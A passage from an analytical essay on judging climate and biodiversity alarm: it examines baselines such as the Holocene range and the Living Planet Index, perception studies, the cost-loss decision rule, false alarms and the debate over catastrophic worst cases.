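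Holocene temperatures are averages over several centuries. For a fairer comparison, Kaufman and McKay (2022), in *Past and future warming*, average modern temperatures over several centuries too, including future ones. On a low-emissions path, the years 1900 to 2300 would average about 1.2 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, with a range of 0.9 to 1.7 °C. On a high-emissions path, they would average 4.1 °C warmer. The IPCC puts the warmest centuries of the Holocene at 0.2 to 1 °C above the same baseline.

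This removes the mismatch, but most of those four centuries haven't happened yet. The average for the last 200 years alone is a little under 0.3 °C, well within the Holocene's range. On a like-for-like basis, the claim that we have left that range therefore depends on a forecast, though a well-founded one, that the warmth will last. Kaufman and McKay think it nearly certain that a warming of at least 1 °C will persist for centuries even on the low path.

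### Wildlife since 1970

Sometimes a comparison starts when people began to keep records, rather than at a baseline chosen for its scientific merits. The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London runs with WWF, measures changes in vertebrate populations since 1970. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline between 1970 and 2022 at 73%.

Many headlines have misreported such figures as the loss of that share of the world's wildlife. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) illustrates the error with two populations of black rhinos. Between 1980 and 2017, the number in Tanzania fell from 3,795 to 160, while the number in Botswana rose from 30 to 50, so together they lost 95% of their animals. The index instead takes the geometric mean of the two ratios (0.04 and 1.67), which is the square root of their product, and gives an average decline of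 74%. If the small population had shrunk by 96% and the large one had grown by 67%, the index would still show a decline of 74%, although the total number of rhinos would have risen by about 65%.

An average decline of 73% also doesn't mean that most populations are shrinking. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that 50% of the 35,803 populations in the index were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable. The declines tend to be much larger than the increases.

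Few of these populations have counts going back to 1970. Researchers calculate how each one changed over the years with data, then average the rates of change. New records can therefore alter the whole curve. The reported decline grew from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in the 2024 edition, but Ritchie explains that almost none of the difference came from recent losses. The index had added populations and dropped species living outside their native range.

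The year 1970 isn't a natural starting point for wildlife either. Charles University (2024), announcing a study by three of its researchers, points out that people had severely exploited many vertebrates in the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, and that these animals have recovered only in the last few decades. A population with 10,000 animals in 1850, 500 in 1970 and 1,000 now would have doubled since 1970 but lost 90% since 1850. The 1970 baseline makes the present look too good for such species, and too bad for any that were unusually abundant in 1970.

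The same three researchers, Anna Toszogyova, Jan Smyčka and David Storch, also fault the calculation, arguing in Springer Nature Communities' *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes* that the index tends to fall even when increases and decreases balance. One difficulty is that a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero. According to *The Living Planet Index*, a blog post by a colleague of theirs, the calculation therefore adds 1% of the population's average size. A population that disappears from the count then appears to have fallen by about 99%, and only a hundredfold increase elsewhere would cancel this out.

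The length of the records matters most. Our World in Data reports tests by the researchers who produce the index. Removing the most extreme 10% of populations reduces the decline from 73% to 64%, and removing populations with less than ten years of data reduces it to 40%.

A decline of 73% over 52 years is about 2.5% a year, and a decline of 40% is about 1% a year, so a bias of 1.5 percentage points a year would account for the whole gap. A bias that small would be hard to spot in a single population. It could arise if researchers tend to start counting where animals are plentiful, since numbers at an unusually good site are more likely to fall than to rise.

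McRae, Marconi and colleagues (2025), who produce the index, replied by defending their treatment of zeros and arguing that removing the short records creates a problem of its own. The tropics, where species are most threatened, have fewer wildlife records than Europe and North America, so an index built only from long records could describe the best-studied places and miss the worst losses. Storch, Smyčka and Tószögyová (2025) answered that misunderstandings about the method persist. Both 73% and 40% are declines, but neither is a settled figure for the world's vertebrates.

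Another group of critics, led by Brian Leung, reanalysed the same data in 2020 and found that the decline came from a few extreme clusters of populations, while 98.6% of populations showed no overall trend. Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, object that Leung's method would fail to detect global warming. As with the tide gauges, finding no trend means little if the method would miss a real one. Even so, a minority of populations could still account for much of the headline figure.

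### What each generation takes as normal

People also have their own baselines. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and to measure losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and that becomes the new normal. If a stock falls by 30% in each of three generations, each generation sees a 30% loss, but the total loss is about 66%.

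People's baseline for normal weather can shift within a few years. In a 2019 study of Twitter posts in the United States, Frances Moore and colleagues found that people commented less on a given temperature after repeated exposure to it, and that their idea of normal weather seemed to come from roughly two to eight years earlier. Unusual temperatures still made posts more negative in tone, which suggests that people had stopped finding the conditions remarkable but had not become used to the discomfort.

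This would make steady warming very hard to notice. If the world warms by 0.2 to 0.35 °C per decade and people compare today with five years ago, they will always find it only 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer, whether the total warming is 1 °C or 3 °C. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, cites a survey in which many people in Florida could not detect how temperatures had risen over five years. Their politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the actual change did.

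### A lake that froze or did not

Liu and colleagues tested whether a different kind of graph would make gradual change easier to see. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

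The analysis included the 766 participants who had paid attention. Those who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The lake-graph group also thought the temperature had changed more, at 7.3 against 6.6, although they had seen no temperatures. The difference remained in a separate experiment that added a trend line to the temperature graph.

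A further experiment with 392 people suggested one reason. The data changed gradually, but 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought they could see a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. A statistical model used to estimate the most likely date of a shift also gave sharper dates for the yes-or-no lake data. A slow rise in temperature can pass for ordinary variation from year to year, but when a lake goes from freezing most winters to freezing in few, the years of ice and the years of open water look like two different periods.

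Liu and colleagues recommend yes-or-no graphs to people who communicate about climate, preferably next to a graph of the gradual change. They stress that their approach doesn't involve selecting data to suit the message. But there was no correct rating out of 10, so the experiment can't show whether the temperature graph made people underrate the change or the lake graph made them overrate it. The lake graph did lead more people to see a sudden shift that wasn't there, which is plainly a mistake.

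The choice of lake matters as much as the choice of graph. A little warming makes the most difference to a lake that freezes about half the time, as the invented lake did in the middle of the period. A colder lake that froze every winter would show no change, even if its town had warmed just as much. Another experiment used five real lakes, chosen because they had the strongest freezing trends, and the gap in ratings grew to 7.8 against 6.7. That selection probably favoured the lake graphs.

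Ice that can no longer carry skaters is a real loss, but a graph of average temperatures does not show it. A yes-or-no graph is most informative when the dividing line marks something that matters to people, as freezing does, and more arbitrary when the line is an average over some chosen period. The "climate stripes", which show each year as a coloured bar, turn from blue to red around the date when temperatures pass such an average, so choosing a different period would move the apparent turning point.

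### Too much from weak signs, too little from strong ones

Even with a fair graph, people have to decide whether a few unusual points mean something has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well they do this. A computer drew balls from a bin that held mostly red ones, and before any draw it could switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. After each ball, the 40 participants estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They earned more for accurate estimates.

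The researchers varied how likely a switch was before each draw, from 2% to 20%, and how different the bins were. In the hardest version, one bin was 60% red and the other 60% blue, so a blue ball was only weak evidence of a switch. In the easiest, the figures were 90%. The participants knew all these figures, so they could in principle have worked out the right answer.

People paid attention to the balls but too little to the odds behind them. In the model Massey and Wu fitted to the answers, people seemed to treat a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%. They also treated weak evidence as stronger than it was and strong evidence as weaker. In the hardest version, a blue ball should have counted as odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the mostly blue bin, but people treated it as about 2 to 1. In the easiest, they treated odds of 9 to 1 as about 5.5 to 1.

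The pattern is relative. On the simplest measure, how far people moved their estimates after a blue ball, they moved too little in 11 of the 12 versions. Practice helped slightly at the start and hardly at all after that.

If people read climate records in the same way, they will tend to make too much of one hot or cool year, which is weak evidence about the long-term trend, and too little of a rise that has continued for fifty years while its known cause has grown. The laboratory task was easier in one important respect, because participants knew how often switches happened and how reliable each ball was. Someone looking at a temperature graph usually has to estimate how often the trend changes from past records, and how reliable each year's temperature is as evidence from the usual scatter between years.

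## When an unusual change justifies alarm

A climate graph can show how unusual a change is, but not whether it is alarming. If the world halved its carbon dioxide emissions within ten years, the fall would be the fastest of the industrial era, yet hardly anyone would find it alarming. The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the world enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following summer. Several eruptions of about that size have happened in the last few thousand years, so another would be alarming even though it would not surprise a geologist.

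### A rule for acting on a probability

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain danger. Suppose protecting a port against a flood costs 1 unit, and an unprotected port loses 20 units if the flood comes.

| | Flood comes | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Port builds a wall | 1 | 1 |
| Port does nothing | 20 | 0 |

If a flood would cause a loss of 20 and has probability p, doing nothing costs 20p on average, while a wall that prevents the loss always costs 1. The wall is cheaper on average when p is above 1/20, or 5%. In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. If the wall prevented only half the damage, the loss avoided would be 10 and the threshold would rise to 10%.

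The port can err by building a wall it doesn't need (a false alarm) or by failing to build one in time (a late alarm). *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) measures each error by its extra cost compared with acting on a perfect forecast. A false alarm costs the port 1. A late alarm costs 19, which is the flood damage minus the price of the wall, because the port would have paid for the wall even with a perfect forecast.

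A test of statistical significance limits false alarms but does not account for how serious a false alarm or a missed change would be. Its usual threshold is also 5%, but that is the chance of seeing data at least this extreme if nothing has changed, whereas the port's 5% is the chance of harm given everything its engineers know.

Suppose a port will flood if the local rate of sea-level rise has doubled from 2 to 4 mm a year. Its engineers think this is 3% likely, which is too low to justify a wall. Their tide gauge then measures an increase in the rate of 3.3 mm a year, with a standard error of 2.2. At 1.5 standard errors, the increase is not statistically significant, but such a reading is about 2.6 times as likely if the rate has doubled as if it hasn't changed. The probability that it has doubled therefore rises to about 7%, which is enough to justify the wall, although nobody has proved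 that the sea is rising faster.

Lenssen found no detectable acceleration of the recent warming in the raw temperatures, but even at the old pace the world would pass 2 °C in about thirty years. A decision about emissions therefore doesn't have to wait until scientists agree on whether warming has accelerated.

### When waiting is too late

The simple rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can also wait and learn more. Suppose the danger is 10% likely, and after a few years the port will know whether it is real. If waiting does no harm, the port pays for a wall only if it needs one, so the average cost is a tenth of the cost of building now. Waiting is the worse choice only if the port would find out too late in at least 47% of the cases where the danger is real. If the danger is 50% likely, that figure drops to about 5%.

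So the case for early action depends heavily on how easily people can act too late, and delayed effects make that easier. William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, points out in Inside Climate News' *Accelerated Global Warming Could Lock Earth Into a Hothouse Future* that ice sheets can keep collapsing after the global temperature has stabilised. Anyone who waits for the sea to rise quickly before cutting emissions will be too late to prevent much of the rise.

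A late alarm does more harm when recovery is slow. According to the estimates Nelissen and colleagues use, the Earth took at least 150,000 years to recover from the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, roughly thirty times as long as people have been writing.

Suppose that preventing some harm costs 1 and that the harm does damage of 1 a year until nature recovers. If recovery takes 20 years, the total loss is 20, so prevention is worthwhile when the harm is more than 5% likely. If recovery takes 1,000 years, that threshold is 0.1%. But economists usually count future losses for less than present ones. If they reduce them by 2% for each year of delay, 20 years of damage counts as about 16 and 1,000 years as about 50, so the threshold is about 6% for the shorter recovery and 2% for the longer one. People who agree about the climate can still disagree about how much slow recovery matters if they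 give different weight to people who will live centuries from now.

Thresholds, such as the critical sizes and rates in the models of collapse, matter most when nobody knows where they are. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026), think the Greenland ice sheet is likely to become unstable somewhere between 0.8 and 3.4 °C of global warming. If every point in that range were equally likely, the chance that the world has passed the threshold would be 23% at today's 1.4 °C and 46% at 2 °C. Each further tenth of a degree would add about 4 percentage points. If we knew that the threshold was 3 °C, we could treat the danger as distant.

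### What false alarms cost

The port's wall is cheap and harms nobody, but some responses to alarm have done great damage. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie write in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped lead several countries to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion. They attribute up to 100 million coerced abortions to China's one-child policy. They also cite Sri Lanka's 2021 ban on synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which was motivated by concern about pollution and contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

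In these cases the remedy did much of the harm, and the people harmed had not chosen it. The rule still works if it counts such harms, but frightened people are likely to underestimate them. The examples are better evidence against coercion and haste than against alarm in general. Building a sea wall or replacing a coal plant because of a forecast that turned out too gloomy would waste money, but it would not be a disaster.

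False alarms can also damage credibility. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Chasing a wolf costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. An attack would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his shouts may be false alarms. In the fable, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

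Roulston and Smith then assume that people respond less often when warnings are given at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, people respond 60% of the time to warnings given at a probability of 60% or more, 30% of the time to those given at 30% or more, and so on. If acting costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather. This result depends on high probabilities being as common as low ones. When high probabilities are rare and people are very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%.

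They recommend that forecasters publish the probability and let people weigh the consequences for themselves, so that nobody has to distort a forecast to keep the audience's trust.

Money and attention are also limited. If thirty dangers pass the 5% test and a government can afford to act on ten, the test doesn't determine which ten to choose. The government should start with those where spending prevents the largest expected loss per dollar. A frightening danger may then rank below a less dramatic one, such as a disease that kills people every year.

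### The dispute over worst cases

The rule is hardest to apply when the possible loss is enormous and its probability is very small or unknown. In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected such cases. (Luke Kemp is not the Kemp who compiled the 194 past temperature changes.) They want more study of whether warming could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as the death of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of essential systems such as food supply. The possible causes they mention include wars set off by climate change and failures that spread from one country to the next.

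Their argument rests partly on uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 3 °C of warming for each doubling, but the IPCC leaves an 18% probability that it is more than 4.5 °C. They also doubt that anyone can assign objective probabilities to the damage. The cost-loss rule needs those probabilities, so they suggest the minimax criterion instead, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes.

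In the port's case, minimax would recommend the wall even if the chance of a flood were one in a million. Minimax can also rule out a remedy. *Climate Endgame* discusses spraying particles into the upper air to reflect sunlight. The typical result might be better than the warming it offsets, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, the world would warm very fast, and that could be worse than never having started. Minimax would reject the spraying if its worst case, however unlikely, were worse than the worst case without it.

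Burgess and colleagues agree that scientists should study catastrophes, but think extreme scenarios already get too much attention. The highest-emissions scenarios account for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, although many researchers now consider them implausible. A more plausible high-end scenario would bring 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and economic damage of roughly 2 to 15% of world output. Even under pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries.

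In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Luke Kemp and colleagues make the fair point that a count of high-emissions scenarios doesn't show how much research there is on catastrophe. A study of maize yields under the highest emissions adds to Burgess's count but may not examine whether hungry countries go to war. Kemp and colleagues also call economic damage models flawed and describe climate policy as insurance against catastrophe.

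The reply then lists five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response to them, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, all five have about a 95% chance of avoiding it, which leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, calls this a mathematical mistake. He multiplies the five 1% chances and gets one in ten billion.

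Both calculations are correct: the chance that at least one layer fails is 5%, and the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion if the failures are unrelated. Neither is a realistic model of a catastrophe. High emissions alone don't kill a quarter of humanity if societies cope, and a failure in one layer makes failure in the next more likely, as Luke Kemp and colleagues accept. Suppose the first layer has a 1% chance of failing, and each later layer has a 50% chance if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all five fail is then about 0.06%, which is six million times Pielke's figure but still far below 5%. These percentages are all invented, so the exercise mainly shows how much the result depends on the links between the layers.

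Pielke also objects that one of the warming estimates in *Climate Endgame*, up to 3.9 °C by 2100, rests on emissions data that end in 2015. He prefers a newer upper estimate of 2.9 °C. Forecasts have since risen somewhat. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, gives about 2.9 °C as the central estimate for 2100 if current policies continue. On the same path, he puts the chance of exceeding 3 °C by 2150 at 77%, 4 °C at about 30% and 5 °C at 6%. By the cost-loss rule, a 6% chance would justify spending up to 6% of the loss that prevention would avoid.

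The US government proposed in August 2026 to remove most results based on the highest-emissions scenarios from its National Climate Assessment. Dessler (2026), a climate scientist, opposes this in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*. He ran a simple climate model with intermediate emissions and 841 sets of assumptions about how the climate responds, all consistent with the warming so far. In 0.5% of the runs, warming by 2100 exceeded the roughly 4 °C that is typical under the highest emissions. Such temperatures therefore remain possible even if the highest emissions are implausible. But that is only about four runs, and the result supports using the highest-emissions scenario as an upper limit, not as a forecast.

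Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) propose a way to use such small probabilities in *The risk of climate ruin*. Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their risk of ruin acceptably low. Society could likewise choose how large a risk of the worst climate outcome to accept, and set its emissions accordingly. This avoids having to put a price on the worst case, though people would still have to agree on the acceptable risk.

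### The hothouse trajectory

Ripple and colleagues worry that the climate could keep warming by itself even after people reduce emissions. They call this path a "hothouse trajectory", as distinct from the hothouse state it might lead to, with lasting extreme heat and seas many metres higher. They count 16 parts of the climate system that could tip, ten of which would add to the warming. Melting Arctic ice, for instance, could weaken the Atlantic's main current, which could dry out part of the Amazon, and the dying forest would release carbon.

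They say science has no precise answer to whether we are at risk of this. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who did not work on the paper, told Eos (*Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*) that such a path is unlikely but severe enough to deserve concern. Her reasoning resembles the cost-loss rule. Inside Climate News reports that many other projections have warming levelling off at 2.7 to 3 °C under current policies.

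Some of the disagreement is about what "self-sustaining" means. Suppose each degree of warming releases enough gas to cause a further f degrees, which releases more gas in turn. If f is less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − f) degrees. If f is 1 or more, the warming never settles. Thierry (2026), in a thread on social media, summarises a study that found that gases from thawing permafrost, wetlands, lakes and wildfires would add 10 to 30% to projected warming. That corresponds to an f of about 0.09 to 0.23, far below the threshold for runaway warming, but it would raise 2.9 °C to between 3.2 and 3.8 °C.

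However, the planet could enter a hothouse trajectory without runaway warming. Ripple and colleagues cite an estimate of about 8 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide once ice sheets and vegetation have fully responded, and Judd and colleagues found the same figure for the last 485 million years. Today's 426 ppm is about 0.6 of a doubling above the pre-industrial level. If it stayed there for many thousands of years, the world would become almost 5 °C warmer, within the 4 to 6 °C range where Johan Rockström, one of Ripple's co-authors, fears the planet could get stuck. But once emissions stop, the sea will continue to absorb carbon dioxide and the level will fall, so the final warming should be smaller.

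The case for alarm doesn't depend on this scenario. Tim Lenton, a tipping-point specialist and co-author of *Climate Endgame*, says the risks to societies will already be profound at 3 °C (quoted in a news report reposted by Xanni, 2026, as *Point of no return*).

### What the deep past can add to the decision

Deep-time comparisons are most useful for judging the most extreme possible losses. Because the Earth has been far hotter without runaway warming, as Halstead argues, the probability that a few more degrees would end all life must be very small. Without that evidence, someone could use the cost-loss rule to justify almost any sacrifice, since the loss would be practically unlimited.

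The past can also show that a danger is possible. The seas stood several metres higher in the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was at most about 2 °C warmer than in the nineteenth century, so we can't dismiss a projected rise of that size as a model error. But this is weaker evidence of how soon such a rise would come, because the ice then had thousands of years to melt.

Past climate changes can't show how much warming would harm present societies, because no comparable warming happened in a world with farms and cities. Estimates of the damage have to be based on crop models, economics and where people live now. Luke Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four regions that grow most of the world's maize. It estimated a 7% yearly chance of production losses above 10% with 2 °C of warming, and an 86% chance with 4 °C.

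They also calculate that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. This assumes fast population growth and the emissions path that Burgess and colleagues call implausible, which leads to about 2.8 °C of warming by then. On Hausfather's central estimate, the world would reach about the same temperature some thirty years later. How many people would then live in those places, and whether they could afford to cool their homes or move, depends on growth, borders and politics in the meantime.
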